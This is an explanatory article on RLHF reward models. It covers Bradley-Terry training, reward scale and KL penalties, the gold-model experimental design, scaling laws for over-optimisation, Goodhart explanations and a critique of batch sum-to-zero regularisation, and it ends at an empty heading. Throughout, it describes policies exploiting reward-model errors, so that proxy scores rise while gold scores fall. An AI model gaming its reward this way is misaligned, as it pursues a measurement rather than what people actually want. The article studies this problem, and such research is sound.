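# Reward model quality and how closely RLHF policies match gold preferences

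## How reward models are trained and how a match with gold preferences is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. It suits aims such as helpfulness or a pleasant tone, which people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and remains a common part of the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

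People cannot grade every response that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to do it. The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score. The language model being trained, known as the policy, then learns to produce responses that score highly. The outcome depends heavily on how well the score tracks what people want, which is hard to study with actual people because they are slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore replace the people with another model, the gold model, which can score any response on demand. They train reward models on the gold model's preferences, train policies against those reward models, and then check how highly the gold model scores the policies' responses.

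### From demonstrations to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the usual process into three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a text-prediction model further on good example responses until it follows instructions. The resulting model is the starting policy.

Next, developers collect preference pairs and train the reward model on them. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred that answer. People often find comparing responses much easier than writing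 an ideal one. The reward model is usually a language model too, with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number.

In the last step the policy trains against the reward model. Four training algorithms come up repeatedly in this research, along with one method that skips training altogether:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses, raises the probability of those that beat a learned estimate of the expected reward, lowers it for the rest, and limits how far one update can move the policy.
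- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the average score of the others.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also samples a group of responses per prompt, but subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
- Online direct preference optimisation (online DPO) samples fresh pairs from the policy, uses the reward model to decide which response wins, and raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's.
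- Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy as it is, draws n responses, and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score.

(The original DPO works from a fixed set of labelled pairs and needs no separate reward model. The online variant needs something to label the new pairs.)

### The Bradley-Terry loss

A preference pair records only which response won. To get scores out of wins, developers usually turn to the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. It converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B to the same prompt, then

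P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is −ln P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the response the annotator actually preferred. Training adjusts the reward model until the average loss is small. Some values:

| Preferred response's score | Rejected response's score | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
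| 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

The loss depends only on the gap between two responses' scores, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same loss as 2 and 1. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another. Some researchers fix the overall level of the scores by adding a term to the loss that pulls the scores in each training batch towards a sum of zero. This gives one kind of regularised reward model, meaning a reward model with an extra term or constraint that should help it stay accurate on unfamiliar responses.

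The scale of the scores does affect the loss. Doubling scores of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.13, although the ranking was already right and stays the same. On a pair that the reward model ranks wrongly, the same doubling raises the loss from 1.31 to 2.13. If every gap is one point wide, doubling all the scores lowers the average loss as long as fewer than about 19 per cent of the pairs are ranked wrongly. More generally, if all gaps have the same width, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of pairs ranked correctly. This means a gap of 1.4 for a reward model that is right 80 per cent of the time and 2.9 for one that is right 95 per cent of the time. Real gaps vary, but a reward model that fits its training pairs better will still tend to spread its scores more widely. If it ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up the scores always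 lowers the loss, so the loss puts no limit on their spread.

### Why the scale matters to the policy

Policy training normally pursues two things together, a high score and closeness to the starting policy. It maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the starting policy's. It is the average, over responses sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the factor by which each response's probability has changed. It is zero if the policy has not changed. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

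Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient β by c. The objective becomes c × average reward − β × KL divergence, which equals c × (average reward − (β/c) × KL divergence), and the factor of c in front does not change which policy is best.

The formula for the best policy gives the same answer. It multiplies the starting policy's probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The result depends only on the ratio of reward to coefficient. If the starting policy produces two responses equally often, and they score 2 and 1 with β = 1, the best policy produces the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other. Doubling the scores to 4 and 2 raises this to 7.4 times, and so does keeping the original scores and halving β to 0.5.

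Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies. The simplest case is two models whose scores differ by a constant factor. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that beat a reference answer with probability 0.99 and 0.999. With raw Bradley-Terry scores and a coefficient of 1, training multiplies the probability of the slightly better response relative to the other by about ten. The factor drops to about 1.01 when they pass the scores through a function that flattens high values but keeps their order. They doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, so the tenfold shift may well be mostly noise.

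Differences in score spread make it easy to compare reward models unfairly. When two policies are trained with the same β, the one whose reward model has more widely spread scores is optimised more strongly. If it gets better results, the cause could be the reward model or the effectively smaller β. Putting the rewards on a common scale helps, as does tuning β separately for each reward model or comparing the policies at equal KL divergence. Some methods avoid the constant-factor problem. GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation, which cancels the factor, and best-of-n sampling depends only on which score is highest.

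### The gold-model design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design that most later experiments follow. Their reason was cost. Estimating preferences accurately takes a large number of human labels, the differences of interest are often small, and tracing a curve means measuring again and again as training goes on. A model can supply all those labels for the price of running it. The procedure goes like this:

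1. Take a strong existing reward model and freeze it. This is the gold model.
2. Sample pairs of responses from the starting policy and let the gold model's scores decide which response in each pair counts as preferred.
3. Train reward models on these labels, changing one thing at a time, such as the size of the reward model, the number of pairs or the loss.
4. Train a policy against each reward model, or run best-of-n sampling with it. The gold model takes no part in this step.
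5. Score the resulting responses with the gold model.

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 labelled pairs and held back a tenth of them for testing. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change which answers it prefers, so they shifted each model's scores to make the starting policy average zero. They set the KL coefficient to zero in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs. They expected the scale of the rewards to make little difference in those runs because their optimiser adjusts for the size of the loss.

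The experiments have grown with the models, but their basic design is the same. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They sample 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and form up to 300,000 pairs.

In step 2, Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, whether the scores were 5.01 and 5.00 or 9 and 1. They had tried drawing the labels at random according to the scores, but found the results noisier. Aouad and colleagues run their experiments with both error-free labels and labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Error-free labels don't show how close the two gold scores were, so Gao and colleagues had to rescale their reward models' outputs afterwards.

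The gold model, the prompts and the starting policy stay the same from run to run, so apart from random variation in training, a difference in the outcome comes from the reward model. This is a great advantage over human studies, where annotators disagree with each other and with themselves. However, a gold model gives each response one number, so its preferences can't be circular, as people's can, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that if no set of Bradley-Terry scores captures the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on which responses went into the training pairs. Labels drawn from a gold model's Bradley-Terry probabilities fit the formula by construction, so experiments that use them probably make Bradley-Terry reward models look better than human data would.

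### What counts as a match

A policy's match with gold preferences can be measured in several ways. The most direct measure is the gold score, the average score that the gold model gives to the policy's responses. Another is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the policy's response gets a higher gold score than a baseline's response. The two measures can rank a policy and its baseline differently. A policy that is slightly better than the baseline on 90 of 100 prompts and much worse on the other 10 has a win rate of 90 per cent but may have a lower gold score than the baseline.

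Win rates also depend on how hard the baseline is to beat. Wang and colleagues trained a larger evaluator on the same human preference data as their reward models and never used it to train a policy. A response counted as a win for helpfulness only if it scored above 85 per cent of the starting policy's responses, and for harmlessness only if it scored above 95 per cent.

Elo ratings extend win rates to many policies at once. A formula of the Bradley-Terry type turns the record of wins and losses into one rating per policy. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64 per cent. Public chatbot leaderboards apply the same principle to human votes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. Reward modelling is a harder use of the formula because a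 training response typically appears in just one comparison, while a leaderboard model appears in thousands. The reward model therefore has to learn from the text what makes a response win.

Accuracy measures the reward model itself, whereas the previous measures concern the policy. It is the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the gold model (or a human annotator). Guessing gives 50 per cent. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. Four responses make six pairs, and a reward model that gets five of the six right has an accuracy of 83 per cent and a tau of 0.67. If there are no ties, tau over a set of pairs is twice the accuracy minus one. Researchers also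 use tau to measure how closely a benchmark's ranking of several reward models matches the ranking of the policies they produce.

High accuracy on pairs from the starting policy does not guarantee high accuracy later, because training moves the policy towards responses the reward model may never have seen. This shift can cause over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls. (Aouad and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the true reward has to fall.) Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy really has become better at earning reward, but the reward was the wrong target. With a gold model, researchers can plot both scores throughout training and see where they diverge.

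### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that reward models can be trained without Bradley-Terry because they only need to put responses in the right order, a property the paper calls order consistency. If a model's scores are any increasing function of the true rewards, the response with the highest score is the best one. Bradley-Terry training is also meant to estimate the probability that one response beats another, which Sun and colleagues describe as potentially a harder problem.

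Nobody observes the true order of the responses, only labels that contain mistakes. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators do better than chance and make fewer mistakes when the true gap between two responses is larger. They prove that a reward model that matches nearly all the labels will also match the true order on most pairs, provided that annotators are right often enough.

As an alternative, they propose an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The reward is the classifier's raw output before conversion into a probability. They compared this method with Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 runs, using gold models as annotators and best-of-500 sampling as the test. Across label error rates from 5 to 38 per cent, the classifiers generally raised the gold score more, and their performance fell less as errors increased. Bradley-Terry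 did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. This exception matters here because labels that always follow the gold score contain no errors. The networks were also small and worked on fixed numerical summaries of the text, so the ranking might not carry over to reward models that are full language models.

The general argument holds for best-of-n sampling, the only setting in which Sun and colleagues tested it. But they claim more broadly that an order-preserving change to the rewards will not affect the results of optimisation. This is false with a KL penalty, as the drop from a factor of 10 to 1.01 shows. Even with a perfect order, training can be slow if the reward variance is low, meaning that the responses a policy is likely to produce have very similar scores.

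No real reward model ranks all responses correctly, so it matters which ones it misranks. For example, given ten responses to a prompt, one reward model might rank nine correctly but put the worst response on top. It would get 36 of the 45 pairs right, an accuracy of 80 per cent, but best-of-10 sampling with it would return the worst response. Another model might put the best response on top and rank the other nine in reverse. Best-of-10 sampling would then return the best response, even though the model's accuracy is only 20 per cent.

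## Larger reward models and more preference data: the OpenAI experiments of 2022

A policy trained for long enough against an imperfect reward model usually produces responses that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much optimisation it takes before this lowers the gold score, and how much a larger reward model or more preference data can delay the drop.

The 6-billion-parameter gold model came from InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.2 billion in most runs. All the models used the GPT-3 architecture. The researchers optimised against each reward model with both PPO and best-of-n sampling.

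One prompt in the experiments was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the one ranked highest by a reward model with 12 million parameters answered that it was a sponge. The reward model scored it at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. Out of 100 responses, the reward model ranked a description of a tornado highest, scoring it at 0.90, while the gold model scored it at −0.34. Out of 30,000, the highest-ranked response was about potholes, and the two models scored it at 0.95 and 0.55 respectively. The gold score varies erratically on single prompts, but its average over many prompts follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls.

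### Two formulas for the gold score

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling the divergence follows from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. It is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

- Best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

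The gold score is measured in standard deviations of the gold model's scores, with the starting policy at zero. The constants α and β must be fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how steeply the gold score rises, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient, which is also written as β.

The researchers found the formulas by trying different shapes, so the fit alone is weak evidence for them. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite, but an alternative with a finite slope predicted the later part of the curve much worse.

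Each formula gives the point at which further optimisation starts to hurt. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the steps are:

1. The slope of d(α − β log d) is α − β log d − β.
2. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1.
3. Putting this value back into the formula gives d(α − α + β), so the gold score at the peak is βd.

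To illustrate with invented constants, suppose α = 1 for two reward models, with β = 0.4 for the weaker one and β = 0.35 for the stronger. With the weaker model, the gold score peaks at 1.79, where log d = 1.5 (d = 4.48) and the KL divergence is about 20. With the stronger model, it peaks at 2.24, where log d = 1.86 and the KL divergence is about 41.

| KL divergence | Gold score, β = 0.4 | Gold score, β = 0.35 |
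|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 41 | 1.65 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.94 |
| 150 | −0.03 | 1.51 |

### What a larger reward model changes

The example keeps α fixed because Gao and colleagues could do the same in their reinforcement learning runs. They used one value of α for reward models of every size, and only β changed, falling by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in parameters. Size therefore affects the gold score only through β. A small reward model and a large one give similar gold scores early in training, and the large one's advantage appears later, when the small one's curve has started to bend. In the table, the two scores differ by 0.06 at a KL divergence of 4 and by 1.15 at 100. Someone who stopped an experiment early could easily conclude that reward-model size hardly matters.

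The peak is also very sensitive to β, because d at the peak is an exponential function of α/β. Cutting β by an eighth, from 0.4 to 0.35, doubles the KL divergence at which the gold score peaks and raises the peak score by a quarter.

In best-of-n sampling, both constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so size can make a difference from the start. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning, but only with the logarithm of n in best-of-n sampling. The gold score also rose to its peak and then fell over a much larger range of KL divergence in reinforcement learning. Comparing two reward models at equal KL divergence therefore makes sense only if the same method optimised against both. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the reward model's own score, the two methods looked much more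 alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first but later reached a higher peak gold score.

### How much preference data it takes

More data generally meant a higher gold score and less over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that number all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The researchers saw no substantial difference between larger and smaller reward models in how many comparisons they needed before they began to improve. Other results inside OpenAI contradicted this finding, and the researchers warned that it might be a quirk of their setup.

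Gao and colleagues tested whether the reward models with little data had received too few training updates. They compared one pass through 2,000 comparisons with four passes through the same 2,000 and one pass through 8,000. The Bradley-Terry losses on held-out comparisons were 0.686, 0.684 and 0.655, respectively, where pure guessing gives 0.693. Repeating the 2,000 comparisons did not raise the gold score, but training on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially with the same number of updates.

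The OpenAI researchers could not describe the effect of data as neatly as the effect of reward model size, because the coefficients α and β changed less regularly with data. To study the effect of data, Aouad and colleagues in 2026 varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, ran best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest gold score that each reward model reached. For their reward model of 0.6 billion parameters, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80 per cent for a line in √M and 57 per cent for a line in M. On the fitted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,000.

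Their explanation starts from an idealised case in which gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws then lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this idealised case they reveal nothing about any other response. However cleverly a reward model uses the data, it can't do better than find the best of those 2M. Only some of them will be relevant to a given prompt, so if p is the relevant share, the gain is at most

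σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

Any policy whose KL divergence is at most K is also subject to a separate limit of σ√(2K), and the lower of the two limits applies. This explains the early rise in proportion to d that Gao and colleagues observed. It also suggests that K should grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

The choice of √(log M) is less certain than the close fit suggests. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost equally well (99.0 per cent), and statistical tests could not distinguish the two, though they favoured √(log M) for the larger models with error-free labels. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, a third of the labels changed, and the curve kept its general shape but fitted slightly less well. They also trained no policies, and instead used best-of-n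 sampling and reweighted responses from the starting policy to imitate the ideal result of training. Still, the curve is smooth from 600 comparisons upwards, so the threshold at 2,000 was probably specific to the models that OpenAI used in 2022.

### Can the test loss stand in for size and data?

Since size and data both help, a developer might want to trade one for the other. Gao and colleagues suggested that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever mix of parameters and data produced that loss. If this were true, developers could choose a reward model by its held-out loss, which takes little compute to measure, before training any policy.

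The researchers plotted the held-out loss of many reward models against the gold score after best-of-1,000 sampling and described the result as only weak evidence for the rule. It is also a fairly easy test, because best-of-1,000 sampling picks among responses from the starting policy, which also wrote the held-out responses. Held-out loss gives little information about how well a reward model scores text from a policy that has moved far from the starting policy during reinforcement learning. Later work on reward models with equal accuracy gives more reason to doubt the rule.

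### Larger policies and KL penalties

Gao and colleagues also tried a 6-billion-parameter policy, which started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation. Gold scores for both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same. This held with both a 12-million-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter reward model, but two policy sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

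In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) also found that larger policies gained less, this time at a much larger scale, when they trained policies of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters against a reward model of fixed size. They measured results on benchmarks, mostly in reasoning, without a gold model, so their study can't show whether the larger policies also over-optimised to the same extent as the smaller ones.

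The result for KL penalties was more surprising, because one of the main reasons for using them is to limit over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues ran PPO with penalties of different strengths, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made training settle at a lower KL divergence but didn't change the gold score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did raise the reward model's own score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores.

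Penalties are still useful, since a developer without a gold model can't see where to stop. The researchers also saw signs that the result might depend heavily on their training settings. For reasons they could not explain, PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. Some developers now leave the penalty out. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, describes about 800 steps of GRPO with a KL coefficient of zero against a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

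### Why the gold score falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had divided it into several categories, and Gao and colleagues used these categories to interpret the two constants.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus random noise that is independent of it. The responses with the highest scores then tend to be good ones that also had lucky noise, so their gold scores are lower than the reward model's scores suggest. If both parts follow normal distributions with an average of zero, the expected gold score of a response is

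reward model's score × gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance)

If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, a response's expected gold score is 0.75 times its reward model score. A response that scores 2 has an expected gold score of 1.5, and one that scores 4 has an expected gold score of 3. Noise of this kind wastes part of the optimisation, but it can't make the expected gold score fall, however long training goes on, because a higher reward model score still means a higher expected gold score.

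Either something else must therefore cause the fall, or the noise must have a different shape. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads the policy to produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that data, so the reward model learns to favour length even where it no longer helps. On this reading, α reflects the noise and β reflects the failures on unfamiliar responses. If larger reward models generalise better, this would explain why β falls as they grow. However, the experiments don't test this explanation separately.

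The shape of the noise matters more than the formula above suggests. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. When such noise is independent of the gold score and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the gold score, the highest reward model scores come almost entirely from noise. As selection for high scores gets stronger, the average gold score falls back to the starting policy's level. It can't fall below that level, because with independent noise a better response is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass any given cut-off. A further fall would require errors that depend on the response, such as a growing preference for padding.

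A KL penalty also doesn't guarantee protection against over-optimisation when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because a policy can greatly raise its average reward with little KL divergence by very rarely producing responses with enormous scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty lets the true gain grow without limit, as long as the true reward has no upper bound. They tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This suggests that heavy tails are not the usual cause of over-optimisation today, although they think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

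### How well the results have held up

The original results come from one gold model, mostly one set of prompts and one family of models from the GPT-3 era. The labels contained no errors. The gold model and reward models shared an architecture, so both may have had the same blind spots, ones that people don't have. If so, the experiments would understate over-optimisation against real preferences. The researchers also left out two reward models below 3 million parameters that performed near chance and did not fit the trend.

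Most later evidence agrees that larger reward models are better to train against. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found this for reward models that output only a verdict, even when they were larger than the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* compares Bradley-Terry reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The larger ones handled unfamiliar responses better. The smaller ones' scores depended more on style, and policies trained against them dropped further in the evaluation once it corrected for style. The size of the benefit is less certain. Hou and colleagues got only modest gains from replacing a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion one, and policy training gained much less from the change than best-of-n sampling did.

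Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict what would happen if developers collected new preferences and retrained the reward model several times during training. Suppose that α and β stay the same and that each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k. The gold scores of the rounds then add up to

d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining for k rounds thus adds βd log k. With β = 0.4 and d = 4.48, a second round adds 1.24, a third 0.73 and a fourth 0.52. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a gold model and found less over-optimisation each time, with gains that levelled off after about three. This matches the formula only loosely, because the formula assumes that each round continues from the last policy, while their best results came from returning to the starting policy every time.

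Over-optimisation also appears in methods that have no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO, IPO and SLiC, which train the policy directly on preference pairs. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the limit on divergence was loose, the best results often came after training on only a quarter of the data.

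Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The rise and fall in win rate is therefore better established than the logarithmic form of the curve.

The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, and the largest did so much less. This is consistent with the OpenAI result on policy size because in direct alignment the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. The policy's implicit reward for a response is a constant times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the response's probability. Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit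 reward had a clear relationship with the win rate. This counts against using the loss to predict how well a policy will perform, at least for these methods.

They trace the problem to preference pairs constraining only the relative probabilities of the responses being compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is lowest when the ratio of A's probability to B's is the same as in the starting policy. If A and B started out equally likely, a policy that splits its probability evenly between them has the same minimum loss as one that gives nearly all of it to C, which no annotator has seen.

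## Plain Bradley-Terry against a batch sum-to-zero penalty

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of a reward model's scores and can let their spread keep growing. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that this makes reward models unreliable on unfamiliar responses. They trained reward models with an added penalty meant to hold the scores near zero and compared them with plain Bradley-Terry models trained on the same pairs. A gold model labelled the pairs and later scored the policies, so this is the most direct test of whether regularising a reward model brings the policy closer to gold preferences.

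Reward models trained with the penalty ranked unfamiliar responses slightly better than plain Bradley-Terry models in most cases. A policy trained against one of them kept improving after the policy trained against the plain model had stalled. However, this comparison involved only two policies, and the paper's equations are inconsistent about what the penalty does.

### Scores and the length of hidden states

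A language model represents the text it has read as a list of numbers called the hidden state. To produce a score, a reward model multiplies each number in the final hidden state, h, by the matching number in a second list, the head W, and adds up the products. The result equals

score = length of W × length of h × cosine of the angle between them

Length here means a vector's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, not the length of the response. Training can widen the gap between two scores by lengthening the head, lengthening the hidden states or changing the hidden states' direction. Changing direction has a limited effect because the cosine of the angle between the head and a hidden state must stay between −1 and 1. Hong and colleagues report that the head's length stays near 1, and they conclude that training lowers the loss largely by lengthening hidden states.

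The claim about the head is plausible. Each of its H weights starts as a random draw with variance 1/(H + 1), so its squared length averages H/(H + 1), or 0.9995 for a head with 2,048 weights. Training also has little opportunity to change the head. One pass through 51,200 training pairs in batches of 128 takes 400 updates. At the learning rate used for the 3-billion-parameter models, an optimiser such as Adam would move each weight by roughly 0.0006 at most, compared with a typical starting size of 0.022. The rest of the network learns just as slowly, but small changes to billions of parameters over many layers can add up to a large change in the hidden state.

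In an invented example, the head has length 1 and two hidden states have length 10, with cosines to the head of 0.2 for the preferred response and 0.1 for the rejected one. The scores are 2 and 1, and the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.31. Doubling both hidden states' lengths gives scores of 4 and 2 and reduces the loss to 0.13 without changing either one's direction. Doubling only the preferred response's length gives scores of 4 and 1 and reduces the loss further, to 0.05. Minimizing the loss can therefore make hidden states both longer and more uneven in length.

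Hong and colleagues call this unevenness the main source of over-optimisation. They found that the average length in plain reward models was sensitive to unfamiliar data. However, they use "over-optimisation" in an unusual sense, to mean that a reward model keeps improving on familiar prompts and responses while its performance on others fails to keep up. Lambert would call this overfitting, and it can happen before anyone trains a policy.

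### Two versions of the penalty

Hong and colleagues call their penalty batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). The printed formula squares the average score in a training batch:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × (average score)²

The coefficient λ was 0.001 in the main experiments. To explain how BSR works, the paper also prints the penalty's gradient, which gives the direction and strength of its pull on each score. According to this second formula, the pull on a response is proportional to that response's own score, so extreme scores get the strongest correction. But this does not follow from the first formula. For n responses with scores r₁ to rₙ and an average score of m:

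- The squared average is m², and its derivative with respect to any one score is 2m/n.
- The average of the squares is (r₁² + … + rₙ²)/n, and its derivative with respect to score rᵢ is 2rᵢ/n.

The squared average has the same gradient for every response's reward in the batch. The printed gradient is for the average of the squares, which is a different penalty.

Suppose a batch has scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3. Their average is zero, so a penalty on the squared average has no effect on training. A penalty on the average of the squares, which is 5, pulls the outer scores towards zero three times as hard as the inner ones. Multiplying all four scores by ten would leave the squared average at zero. In a batch with a negative average, the squared-average penalty would push even a very high score higher, because it raises every score in the batch.

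A third, similar version is an option in TRL, the Hugging Face software library that Hong and colleagues adapted. Hugging Face's documentation page, *Reward Modeling*, credits the idea to a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues. The penalty is the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, with a recommended weight of 0.01, and it is off by default. It pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero but does not act on the gap between the two scores.

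The three penalties treat the same scores very differently:

| First pair | Second pair | Squared average | Squared pair sum, averaged over pairs | Average of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | −1, −3 | 0 | 16 | 5 |
| 3, −3 | 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 5, 3 | 1, −1 | 4 | 32 | 9 |
| 6, 2 | −2, −6 | 0 | 64 | 20 |

Only the average of squares limits the gap within a pair. For a correctly ranked pair centred on zero, with a gap of g, the Bradley-Terry loss widens the gap with a gradient of size 1/(1 + e^g), while the penalty narrows it with a gradient of size λg/2. These balance at a gap of about 5.8 when λ is 0.001 and about 3.9 when λ is 0.01. Limiting the gap would restrain the stretching of hidden states in the way Hong and colleagues describe.

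The squared average has a much weaker effect on the spread. A reward model can bring it to zero by subtracting the same constant from every score, which changes no gap and no ranking. Some pressure remains because batch averages fluctuate. For B randomly chosen pairs, the expected penalty is

μ² + V/B

where μ is the overall average score and V is the variance of the pairs' midpoints. With 128 pairs and λ = 0.001, V gets a weight of less than 0.00001. The weight would be larger if the software applied the penalty separately to small parts of each batch, as it might when several processors share the work. But even with one pair at a time, the penalty would act on the midpoint and leave the gap alone.

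The claimed mechanism depends on which version the experiments used. If they used the squared average, a direct pull on extreme scores can't explain the results, because that penalty exerts none. The published descriptions don't settle the question. In their abstract for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Hong and colleagues write that BSR centres the sum of each batch's scores on zero, which fits the squared average. They add in the lay summary of *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that balancing the scores this way prevents extreme ones, which would follow from the average of squares.

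The results suggest that the penalty did more than shift the scores. When Hong and colleagues raised λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 in a later test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, accuracy rose by almost 8 percentage points on one kind of pair and fell by more than 5 on another. A penalty that mainly fixes the overall level could hardly cause such changes. The experiments may well have used the average of squares, but only the code or a direct comparison of the versions could confirm it.

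### Ranking unfamiliar responses

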